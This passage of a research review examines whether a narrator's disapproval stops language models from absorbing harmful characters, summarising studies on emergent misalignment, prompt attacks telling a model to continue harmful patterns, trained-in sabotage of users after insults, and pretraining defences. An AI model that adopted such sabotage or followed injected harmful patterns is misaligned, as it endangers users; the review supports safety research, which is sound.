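| Question-and-answer pairs labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 68.0% |

The negative-example label is the closest of these to a condemning narrator, and it kept misalignment at zero. But labelling the pairs as other people's cases, which expresses no disapproval, produced only one misaligned reply in 128, so disapproval could add almost nothing to the effect of attributing the answers to somebody else. This fits the quoted-character account at least as well as it fits the idea that the model responds to the narrator's attitude.

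The eight presentations in the table also leave out two that would correspond more closely to the kitchen documents. One would praise the advice without asking the model to copy it, as Harrow's admirer praises his speech. The other would combine the negative-example label with the instruction to continue, to test whether disapproval can counteract pressure to imitate. The results also come from a single set of answers in one subject, and a count of zero in 128 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

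The instruction to continue did not cause misalignment without harmful content. Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of matching length and asked the 35 unrelated questions again. With the instruction, 54.3% of replies were misaligned after harmful documents in both subjects, and none were after safe documents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would predict this, since a model told to copy reckless advice should give reckless advice. In the finance experiment, a prompt that described a misaligned character without any examples produced 68.8% misaligned replies, so the harmful answers may work mainly by showing the model which character to play.

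When the user's message told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, between 40.0% and 56.2% of its replies were misaligned. Adding a system message that described the harmful text as untrusted evidence reduced this to zero in 105 replies, for both subjects and both wordings of the attack. However, developers train models to give system messages priority over user messages, and a narrator in a story has no such priority.

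Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal cause in a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction that tracked the combined effect of harmful content and the instruction to continue. Steering along it changed the misalignment rate no more reliably than steering along control directions, so they don't claim that the direction causes the behaviour.

### The source of the harmful words

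In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied where the harmful answers came from. In one version, the conversation history showed the assistant giving the answers itself. In the other, the same text came back from a software tool that the assistant had called. The last user message either asked the new question alone or also told the model to continue the earlier pattern. The table gives the rates of misaligned replies, with 105 replies behind each figure:

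| Model and subject | Assistant's own answers | The same, told to continue | Tool output | The same, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

How much the source of harmful text matters can vary widely between models. Gemini followed the instruction almost equally well whether the text appeared as its own earlier answers or as tool output. Grok mostly followed it only when the text appeared as its own answers. After those answers, Grok had recommended executing all criminals, but in one reply to tool output it declined to continue the pattern and recommended rehabilitation.

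The contrast in Grok was large, at 34.3 points for finance and 17.1 for sports, but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.094 and 0.063). The test treated the questions as only seven groups, so it had little power. The automatic judge flagged only two of 11 sampled Gemini replies to the instruction, while a human reader found all 11 misaligned, so Gemini's true rates may be considerably higher.

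GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies after either demonstrations or documents, but this screening test had only 32 replies per condition, too few to rule out rates of up to about 11%. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect with false beliefs and almost none with finance. In the open-weight Qwen and Mistral models, demonstrations didn't consistently cause more misalignment than documents, even when the prompt held 128 of them. The demonstrations caused too little misalignment in these models for a different presentation to reduce, so the lack of a gap doesn't show that the models disregard framing.

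### Stories before moral questions

The harmful excerpts in Liu and colleagues' experiments were only about 33 words each. Longer text might affect a model even when nothing presents it as behaviour to copy. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, using 300 negative stories. A hundred were first-person accounts of killings, adapted from criminal cases, and the others described everyday wrongs such as deception and invasion of privacy.

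After giving a model such stories, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions from the Moral Scenarios part of MMLU, a large collection of test questions. Each question describes two actions and asks which, if any, are clearly wrong. An example in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) pairs driving very fast on a racetrack with driving very fast in the suburbs. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The accounts of killings lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 60.0% to 49.2% and Mistral-7B's from 52.7% to 38.7%, while the accuracy of a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model barely changed.

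Yu and colleagues used no story as the comparison and report no test with harmless stories of the same length, so length could explain much of the drop. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), researchers padded MMLU questions to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce the relevant parts of 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Padding with blank space also lowered accuracy. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that even a few hundred distracting tokens can shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and that the loss of accuracy from long inputs occurs mainly on medium and hard problems.

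A lower score can also mean that a model has become stricter rather than more tolerant of wrongdoing. Yu and colleagues report that the GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 began to excuse mildly unethical acts, while Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 began to condemn harmless ones. Only the first change resembles the influence of a bad character. This classification needs some caution because it includes two Qwen models that are missing from the list of models tested.

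Yu and colleagues' comparison of first-person and third-person stories is stronger evidence. They told equivalent events both ways, so length can't easily explain a difference, and the first-person versions lowered accuracy more in several models. When a killer tells his own story, no separate narrator describes him to the reader. Both kitchen documents describe Harrow in the third person, so this evidence suggests his influence should be weaker than if he told the story himself. But they didn't vary whether the narrator approved of the crime.

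Yu and colleagues also gave models stories about bullied students whom nobody helped, then asked for advice on behalf of a bullied student. Without the stories, the models advised talking to someone trustworthy. After reading them, one model suggested that it might be safer to stop hoping for help, which is close to Harrow's "Nobody is going to help you." These stories were about the victims, so the model may have reproduced their despair rather than the bullies' malice. A condemning narrator who dwells on the apprentice's misery might have the same effect. The paper prints selected replies of this kind but doesn't report how often they occurred.

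### Why the effect of a prompt may not carry over to training

A prompt experiment can't measure the shift after training, because the weights never change. It measures how far a document d in the prompt moves the unchanged model's activations a₀ along the persona vector v̂ when the model answers an unrelated request q:

v̂ · [a₀(d, q) − a₀(q)]

When the document is in the prompt, the model can also act on the label "negative examples" because it is still in the context when the model writes its reply. If the model was trained on the document instead, a later conversation, such as one where a user asks for a recipe, doesn't include the narrator's disapproval.

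A model could also interpret a label correctly and still learn the text it labels, since next-token training rewards it for predicting both. Labelling the examples in Gemini's prompt as negative kept its misaligned replies at zero, but warnings in the training data didn't stop Enkhbayar's model from learning to write vulnerable code. Although the two results come from different models and measure different things, they show that a label that works in a prompt may not work in training.

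In the prompt experiments, Gemini rarely adopted the behaviour in text that the prompt attributed to somebody else. This weakens one objection to the author-inference and quoted-character accounts, that models often fail to distinguish using words from mentioning them. The results do not establish whether a training step draws on that distinction.

A model can use facts in its prompt to answer questions that it fails after fine-tuning on the same facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of invented celebrities, such as the director of a made-up film. Some descriptions always came after the celebrity's name, and the model had to pick the name from the description. It was almost perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the same data, its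 accuracy was near zero because it preferred names it had learned to produce in other examples, regardless of the description.

The fine-tuned model did much better when the researchers also trained it on inferences that a model had drawn from the same facts in a prompt. A narrator's explicit judgement might help in a similar way, by stating a conclusion that the model would not otherwise learn in training, though models may not learn character traits the way they learn facts.

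Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment from prompting with misalignment from training in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models' answers were less evil on more distant questions, with an average correlation of −0.745 between distance and how evil the answers were. When the researchers instead put eight evil answers in the original models' prompts, the average correlation was +0.429, so misalignment from the prompt didn't fade with distance as it did after fine-tuning. Part of this difference may come from the content, because the prompts contained openly evil answers to general questions, while the training data was insecure code.

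A model's resistance to harmful prompts is also weak evidence that it will resist harmful training. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no misaligned replies after eight demonstrations of false beliefs or risky financial advice. The same model became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

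## Experiments that train on web documents, stories and reactions

In most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far, the harmful text was the Assistant's own answer. But much of the text that models learn from consists of web pages, stories and remarks by other people. Researchers have recently trained models on such text. None varied a narrator's stance, but their results show how far a model's character can change when the training text is not written as the Assistant's own words.

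### Web pages that activate persona features

Vetter and colleagues wanted to know what kind of text the features behind emergent misalignment come from. They made four open models misaligned by fine-tuning them on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, then used sparse autoencoders to find the features whose activation rose, as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. They tested by steering which of these features could make a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an "uncensored" or evil assistant. Adding its direction made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most damaging fine-tuning.

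They ran one million web documents, split equally among 24 topics, through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly each of 23 such features responded on average. Some of the top documents describe villains, often on fan sites. Others concern domination and coercive control, and include first-person accounts of abuse. A third group covers varied subjects in an ironic, mocking tone. The developers of these models haven't published their pretraining data, so the ranking shows what kind of text activates a feature but not which text created it.

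Text that condemns cruelty may activate some of these features, as a news report exposing sexist remarks activated latent #10 in GPT-4o. According to an automatically generated description, one of Llama's features responds to language about gaslighting and relationship abuse, including the effects on victims. Many people who write about such abuse presumably disapprove of it, yet adding the feature's direction to Llama made 21% of its answers misaligned.

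### A feature can rise without worse conduct

To check the ranking, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the corresponding model on each feature's top 1,000 documents. In every example, the user wrote "Tell me about this" and the Assistant replied with the raw web page. The feature rose in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight of them it was among the 200 features that rose most. They report no matching figure for random web pages, so training on any web text might account for part of the rise.

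The models trained on raw pages often answered questions with text that looked like a web page, so the researchers prepared cleaner training sets for three of the features. In one version, a model wrote a suitable question for each document, and GPT-4o-mini removed the web clutter while keeping the content and tone. In a synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer based on each document. The table shows the results for the two Gemma models after training on 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model.

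| Training text | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, top documents | 2.29% | 73.33% | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written, random documents | 3.75% | 66.25% | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic, based on top documents | 6.25% | 16.25% | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic, based on random documents | 3.75% | 9.17% | 3.96% | 8.75% |

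No model trained on human-written documents exceeded 4.58% in any setting. The synthetic pairs did more damage, partly because of their subject matter. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5) when the pairs came from top documents as when they came from random ones. The researchers point out that the true uncertainty is larger, because the answers are repeated samples for only eight questions and each model was trained once.

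The contrast between human-written and synthetic text is weaker than it looks. An answer has to be coherent to count as misaligned, and the models trained on human-written pages gave many incoherent answers. Among coherent answers, Gemma 3's misalignment rate is 4.58 / (100 − 32.08) ≈ 6.7% after human-written documents and 11.5% after synthetic pairs. Gemma 2's rates are 8.6% and 7.5%, so the gap disappears. At the lowest learning rate, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 2.5% of the time after human-written documents and 2.1% after synthetic pairs.

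These experiments therefore don't establish that human-written text about villains is harmless, but they do show that a persona feature's activation can change without a clear change in behavior. The size of that change is also a poor guide to how much the feature affects behavior. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise was among the five that rose most after each kind of harmful fine-tuning, but steering with it produced at most 10% misalignment. A feature for megalomaniacal declarations ranked only between 74th and 330th by increase, yet steering with it produced 36% misalignment.

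Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona formed in pretraining to the role of the Assistant, and that synthetic question-and-answer pairs do this efficiently. This would fit the quoted-character account, because a fan page about a tyrant describes somebody else, while a synthetic answer based on that page can turn the tyrant's outlook into the Assistant's own advice. But the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of model-generated wording.

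### The missing condemnations

The cleaned and synthetic sets could not have tested the effect of condemnation, because the selection process favoured documents that don't condemn the harm. A model scored each document from 0 to 10 for whether it conveyed, normalised or advocated harmful behaviour "without condemning it". In the scoring instructions, a third-person passage about a man who tells his partner she is crazy until she apologises, with no comment from the narrator, scores 6. A survivor's account in which she looks back and sees how her partner wore down her sense of self scores 2. A list of warning signs of abuse scores 0.

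In the later steps, the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini not to moralise or add warnings, so most of the resulting training text was probably neutral or endorsing. The raw top documents had not gone through this selection and may have included condemnations, but the researchers did not separate them by stance. The existing scores wouldn't be enough to do so, because a score of 0 covers neutral, educational and condemning text.

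### Stories with a neutral narrator

The stories in *Story Imprinting* are closer to the kitchen documents, because a narrator describes a character who does harm. In one experiment, a helper turns to subtle sabotage after an insult. The model that added the narration was told to keep it neutral and not to comment on the characters' actions or describe their thoughts. The Assistant picked up the sabotage anyway, so attributing harmful behavior to a character in the third person is not enough to keep the Assistant from adopting it. *Story Imprinting* did not test a narrator who condemned the helper, although a different instruction would have produced one.

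The strength of this effect depends on the test. In the main test, the simulated user reacted to the conversation, so a model that gave harmful advice after an insult may only have been giving in to an angry person. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages. In one scenario, the user mentions using supplemental oxygen, later insults the Assistant's writing style, and then asks whether to read by a battery-powered candle or a wax one. After training on 100 sabotage stories out of 6,000, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the dangerous option. After training on 2,000 sabotage stories, it did so 8% to 64% of the time, depending on the scenario. So a few cruel speeches in a large collection might have less effect than the main test suggests.

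Narration alone had a large effect in the stories that hinted at a helper's tastes through body language. Two judge models had screened out stories whose narration named a preference. Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 66% of the time after training on stories in which the helpers seemed to like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support. It did so 16% of the time after training on stories with the opposite body language, and 43% of the time after training on stories with neutral narration. The change extended to tasks not in the stories. Models trained on helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets preferred logic puzzles to choosing comforting films and books 61% of the time, compared with 32% for models trained on helpers who seemed to dislike spreadsheets.

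The Assistant adopted the feelings that the narration gave to the helper. The kitchen documents similarly say that Harrow enjoys the boy's fear. If the Assistant learns from narration in the same way, that sentence could strengthen the toxic persona, even though the narrator includes it to condemn Harrow.

### Characters who resemble the Assistant

The researchers call the stronger influence of similar characters the *affinity effect*. They measured it by training Kimi-K2.6 on two sets of 4,000 stories at once. In one set the character was helpful and polite, and in the other he differed in one respect. When told not to do something, the character in one set started talking about bees and the character in the other about crows. The Assistant's choice of animal showed which character had influenced it more. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

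The helpful character had more influence than a sarcastic helper, a dismissive character, a saboteur, a peer who asked questions, and a polite person who needed help. The gap was widest for the dismissive character and narrowest for the person who needed help, whose quirk appeared about 20% of the time, compared with 30% for the helpful character's. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs influenced the Assistant no more than stories about humans did. This weakens the idea that cruelty from an AI adviser would be far more dangerous than cruelty from a human cook, and suggests that a character's manner and role may matter more than whether it is an AI or a human.

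These results are awkward for the author-inference account. A story in which a helper mentions bees is little evidence that its author has that habit, and none of the personas a model learns in pretraining is likely to have it either. The researchers instead describe the transfer as a match between internal states. Suppose the model is in state s just before a character acts. Training teaches it to produce behaviour B from states like s, and the Assistant then shows B whenever an ordinary conversation puts the model in a similar state:

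s(story) → B generalises to s(chat) → B, if s(chat) is similar enough to s(story)

This description suggests another way early condemnation could protect the Assistant. If the narrator condemns Harrow before he speaks, the model's state just before the speech reflects that a bully is about to talk. A user's request for a recipe will seldom put the model in such a state. If the admiring narrator has introduced Harrow as an honest teacher, the state is closer to that of an Assistant about to give feedback.

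### What follows for Harrow and his narrator

The affinity effect is only indirect evidence that Harrow would have little influence on the default Assistant. The experiments measured whether the Assistant picked up a dismissive character's harmless quirk of talking about crows, not whether it became more dismissive. Harrow has no such quirk, and the concern is whether the Assistant would pick up his manner.

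A model may still learn the habits of a character who has little influence on the default Assistant. When the researchers added a system message that called for a dismissive persona, the model used the dismissive character's quirk more than the helpful character's. A similar message brought out the sarcastic character's quirk, though the saboteur's appeared less clearly. A model trained on Harrow's speeches might therefore be polite by default and sneer at a user who asks for a brutally honest mentor.

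The narrator resembles the Assistant more than Harrow does. He explains events to a reader in clear prose and judges them calmly, which is much of what the Assistant does. When a user has asked for the story, his sentences are also the Assistant's reply. Another experiment in the study suggests that even a superficial resemblance can matter. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name and filled it in at the end, so that Yale might appear on a helper's mug or sweatshirt in one story and Wichita State in another. The Assistant showed the quirk of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and the quirk of the other helpers 21.7% of the time. The researchers aren't sure why. A narrator's educated style might have a similar effect.

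Characters' moral opinions can carry over to the Assistant in the same way. In another set of stories, some characters argued for protecting future generations and others for helping people alive today. When the characters from elite universities argued for future generations, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the characters' universities at random. A narrator's opinion that it is shabby to frighten a boy might carry over too, but these opinions came from characters in dialogue, and no experiment in the study gave the narrator an opinion.

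If narrators do have this influence, the admiring narrator might do more harm than Harrow himself, because he resembles the Assistant about as closely as the condemning narrator does and thinks Harrow was right. A difference between models trained on the two kinds of document could then come entirely from the narrators' opinions, even if the models learned Harrow's speech in the same way from both. Comparing both models with one trained on a neutral version would show whether the condemning narrator reduces harm or the admiring one adds it.

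The affinity effect also appeared when the researchers trained a base model directly on the stories, without a user's request. But it became much weaker when they mixed the stories with other text, as pretraining would, which further limits both possibilities.

### First-person reactions

A narrator's disapproval is a reaction to an event, and a model can learn more from short reactions than they state. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this using a theory from psychotherapy. Aaron Beck, whose work underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, held that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, memories, explanations and ways of coping. If models learn in a similar way, training them on the thoughts alone should change the rest.

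The researchers had GPT-4o write brief reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, as someone with one of six beliefs about themselves would: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They fine-tuned ten open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, each time on about 343 reactions from a single belief. Few reactions named the belief. The researchers then used a questionnaire written by clinicians, which gave six possible replies to each of 96 situations, one per belief, and recorded which reply the model assigned the highest probability.

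On parts of the questionnaire that the training had not covered, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, up from 16.7%. Part of this increase was a general shift towards positive or negative replies, and part was specific to the belief. The change also affected unrelated tasks. As the researchers predicted, models trained to react as incapable people chose "I don't know" more often on factual questions, in all five sets of models they tested. On questions that both the capable and incapable versions could answer correctly, the incapable version put 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability on "I don't know".

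One check weakens the case that the model acquired a genuine belief. Training might make certain sentences more probable whatever the question. To control for this, the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the bare prompt "Say something". The shift in Llama-3.1-8B then fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same kind. This result is closer to what the word-association account predicts, but that account would not easily explain the "I don't know" answers, because the phrase was about as rare in the incapable character's reactions as in the worthless character's.

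### The same reactions in another person's head

Wu and colleagues also trained three models on the same sentences, presented in four ways. The table shows the shifts towards the trained belief, in percentage points.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own written thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
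| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the thoughts to Sam removed at most a quarter of the effect. In Liu and colleagues' prompt experiments, by contrast, labelling harmful answers as other people's cases removed nearly all the misalignment. The two studies used different models and measures, but they suggest that attribution protects a model much less in training than in a prompt. This is evidence against the idea that a model will store Harrow's attitude as a fact about Harrow. After training on Sam's thoughts, the models changed their judgements of Sam slightly more than their judgements of themselves, but they also changed their judgements of Jordan, who appeared nowhere in the training data.

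The presentation still affected the size of the shift, but not by making the sentences harder to learn. The loss fell by similar amounts in all four cases, and Qwen3-8B shifted least from the worksheet version even though it learned that version best. As in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with tagged statements, a frame influenced what the model took from a text without affecting how well it predicted the text. Whose thoughts they were can't fully explain the differences, because the model's own thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts. The four versions also differ in layout, and none of them expresses a view about the thoughts.

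### Disapproval as a learned trait

The short reaction "It was a shabby thing to say to a frightened boy" comes from a belief, roughly that strong people shouldn't bully weak ones. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred such reactions might strengthen the belief behind them, and that the effect would be greatest where the narrator's words are the model's own reply. Training on the condemning documents could then make the Assistant kinder than it was before. It would have learned from the narrator's reactions, whether or not they also changed what it learned from Harrow.

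What the model would learn from the narrator is less certain, because his reactions could come from sympathy for the apprentice or from contempt for people who do wrong. A model that learned sympathy would comfort a frightened user, while one that learned contempt might lecture a user who admits to shouting at a colleague. Wu and colleagues found that negative beliefs of all three kinds lowered the models' stated confidence and the trust they showed in a simple money game, so some of what spreads is general negativity. A narrator who condemns someone in every story might pass on a little of that too.

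The usual misalignment questions would probably not detect such a trait. Wu and colleagues used these questions to test models trained on each of the six beliefs. The models had changed in ways the questions weren't designed to find, and at most one answer in 800 counted as misaligned, compared with 9% to 17% for models trained on reckless financial, medical or sporting advice.

A narrator might weaken Harrow's influence even if the model doesn't understand that the narrator disapproves. When the researchers replaced some of the reactions in a training set, the target belief was less distinct in the trained model if the new reactions expressed a different belief than if they were neutral. The average difference was 6.2 points over 36 comparisons. A second voice with a strong attitude, such as Harrow's narrator, may therefore interfere with the first. But the competing beliefs in this test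 were all negative beliefs about the self, so the test doesn't show what happens when one voice condemns another.

Training on human voices can also change an assistant regardless of the attitude those voices express. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained three models on emotionally neutral reactions. Two of them became less likely to suggest that distressed users seek help, by 33 and 23 percentage points. In *Story Imprinting*, stories of moral debates that gave both sides equal prestige still raised GPT-4.1's preference for a future-focused charity from 16.3% to 69.2%. So if a model trained on the condemning kitchen documents turned out colder than the original, neither Harrow nor his narrator would necessarily be the cause.

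## Pretraining on harmful text that has been rewritten or annotated

Most of the training experiments described so far fine-tuned a finished model on a few thousand examples. In pretraining, a developer would have to add disapproval to millions of harmful documents, so another model has to write it. That model can rewrite each document or insert a comment and leave the original text unchanged.

### Rewriting harmful pages

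Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They had Llama-3.1-8B turn pages that scored 1 to 3 into lessons for children, such as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations between a parent and a child. One page displayed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that racism led people to do very hurtful things. For pages that scored 4 or 5, they generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request based on the page, then turned these refusals into articles with a moral lesson.

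They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several mixtures of this material and taught each one to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school math problems, a harmless task that still tends to weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
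|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The model trained on only the safest pages complied more often than the one trained on unfiltered pages. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten pages more than reversed the increase. The researchers say the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but in their figures the lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, the refusals by 8.5, and the rewritten pages by 10.2. Each mixture includes everything in the row above it, so the table doesn't show what the lessons would do alone.

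These results favour rewriting over filtering, but they don't test the effect of the narrator's stance. The instructions required the rewriting model to remove or rephrase harmful wording and to make every sentence safe on its own. "You're slow, and everyone here knows it" would fail that requirement whatever the narrator said next, so the instructions rule out a document that quotes Harrow in full and condemns the insult. A rewritten page also has a different format and intended reader, so the improvement can't be attributed to its attitude.

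Compliance with harmful requests is also a poor measure of character, because a model can refuse almost everything and still be unpleasant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested the finished model from this project, which refused 33.2% of harmless requests that merely sounded sensitive. The paper's own models of the same size refused 13.6% to 17.2%. With the paper's instruction training in place of the original, the project's model refused 17.3% of the harmless requests but complied with more of the harmful ones. Some of the original model's safety therefore came from a general readiness to refuse, although Maini and colleagues had found no excess refusals on a different set of harmless requests.

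One part of their project kept harmful text in its original wording. They inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions making up 5% of each harmful passage. Combined with the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests to about 8%. However, the token is a fixed label, and it can also help in a way unrelated to character. As the model writes, a search procedure can discard the continuations after which the model gives the token the highest probability.

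### Topical and toxic pages

People who filter training data sometimes distinguish *topical* pages from *toxic* ones. A topical page discusses a harmful subject, like a history of lynching or a guide for bullied children. A toxic page is itself harmful, for instance because it abuses someone or encourages violence. The difference depends on how a page treats its subject, so filtering by a list of forbidden words can't reliably separate the two.

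The condemning kitchen document is topical overall but contains a toxic passage. A filter that keeps all topical pages would keep Harrow's speech, while one that removes any page with abusive language would also remove the narrator's judgement of the speech.

The scale in *Safety Pretraining* mixes the two categories. A page can score 3 either for prejudiced remarks about a social group or for briefly mentioning self-harm or a crime. The resulting classifier also makes many mistakes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used it to select harmful documents and had a stronger model check 975 pages with the top score. The stronger model judged 61% of them harmless or nearly so, including safety data sheets and source code, and confirmed the top score for only 2.7%. Much of the "harmful" text in that experiment therefore probably contains nothing like Harrow's speech.

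### Comments inside unchanged documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserts a short *reflection* into documents without changing their original words. The researchers added reflections to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token training set. They chose every document that the classifier had scored 3 or higher, along with an equal amount of harmless text so that reflections would not appear only with harmful text.

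A separate model wrote the reflections, guided by a charter of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and harm. The reflections are in the first person, average 53 tokens, and cite the relevant articles by number. Each one appears at a random point in the document and comments only on the text before it. It follows a special marker that later introduces the Assistant's replies.

If the reflection came straight after Harrow's speech, the model might read the marker and then something like "I don't think anyone should humiliate a frightened boy to teach him a trade," with the number of an article on dignity. The story would then continue as if uninterrupted.

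The training loss covers the document and the reflection, but not the marker. The model therefore learns to predict Harrow's speech just as it would have without the reflection, and learns to predict the reflection too. The researchers also prevented the model from using the reflection to predict the rest of the document, and adjusted the position numbers of later tokens to hide the interruption.

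They compared five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Version | Loss on harmful documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | None |
| Filtered | No | None |
| Early | Yes | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Yes | Only in the final stage |
| Early and late | Yes | In both |

In the late stage, the models saw the annotated documents again, but the loss covered only the reflections. The early and late versions therefore learned to predict the same tokens, but at different times. All five versions then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the Assistant expressed the charter's values in the first person and cited its articles.

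The early reflections made a clear difference after post-training. On 678 questions with four possible actions, one of which followed the charter, the early version chose that action 66.7% of the time and the plain version 55.2%. The researchers also used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The early version chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the plain one. The plain version did best on one type of dilemma, which was about resisting human attempts to modify the AI.

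Late reflections had little effect on either of these measures, but they protected against jailbreaks at least as well as early reflections did. The same training text can therefore have different effects on whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it prefers a decent course of action.

Before post-training, the early version scored 52.1% on the charter questions and the plain version scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). On the dilemmas, the early version led by 2.8 points. The larger advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers matched the style and values of the reflections. The researchers call this *persona binding*, meaning that pretraining makes a character available and post-training attaches it to the Assistant.

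To test directly whether anything carried over from the reflections, they removed all conversations that cited a particular article from post-training, then gave the model prompts to which that article was relevant. Averaged over five articles, the early version still cited the missing article at 21% of its normal rate. The plain version never cited it, since it had no way of knowing that the article existed. This shows that the Assistant can pick up material from comments on other people's text, but not that it cares about the rules it cites.

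The effects were weaker in models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. On the charter questions, the early version scored 37% and the plain version 26%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the dilemmas, the early version's advantage was only 2.2 points. The researchers take the difference between the two model sizes as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but they compared only two sizes, and their confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

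### Reflections compared with a narrator's disapproval

This experiment is close to the kitchen documents in one respect. The plain and early versions were trained on the same harmful documents, word for word and in the same order, so the difference between them must come from the reflections, not from softer wording.

The reflections come after the harmful passage, so they can't change how the model predicts it, as a frame placed before it could. They can work only by teaching the model sentences of disapproval. This trains the Assistant's own voice, much as the first-person reactions in Wu and colleagues' experiments did. The early version could have learned as much cruelty from the harmful documents as the plain version, but behaved better because it had also learned a well-behaved character that counteracted the cruelty.

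The voice also differs, because Harrow's narrator belongs to the story and speaks as its author, while a reflection comes from outside the story, under the same marker as the Assistant's later replies. When the researchers rewrote the reflections in the third person for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the benefit on the charter questions almost disappeared. This suggests that a narrator's disapproval, such as "It was a shabby thing to say to a frightened boy," might not help much either. But the post-training conversations were still in the first person, so the third-person reflections may have failed because they no longer matched those conversations.

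Replacing the reflections with short summaries also did little to improve results on the charter questions. A summary is roughly a neutral comment, so adding just any text about the document isn't enough. But the summaries lacked the moral judgement, the first-person voice and the charter's articles, so the result doesn't show which of these matters. No version of the model was trained on comments that approved of the harm. The ordinary reflections weren't all condemnations, since half of the annotated text was supposed to be harmless.

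Placing reflections at the end of the document gave clearly worse results on the charter questions than placing them in the middle, but slightly better results on the dilemmas. In both positions, a reflection comments only on text the model has already read, so this comparison does not test whether condemnation works differently before a harmful passage than after it.

The researchers also didn't measure a toxic persona direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that such a direction forms very early in pretraining, so it would be useful to know whether early reflections weaken it or only give the Assistant a better character to adopt. The charter questions can't distinguish these possibilities.

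### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues varied what an AI did in the training documents, but not what a narrator thought of the AI's action. Each synthetic document described an AI choosing either an aligned or a misaligned action and explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. These documents made up about 1% of the pretraining text.

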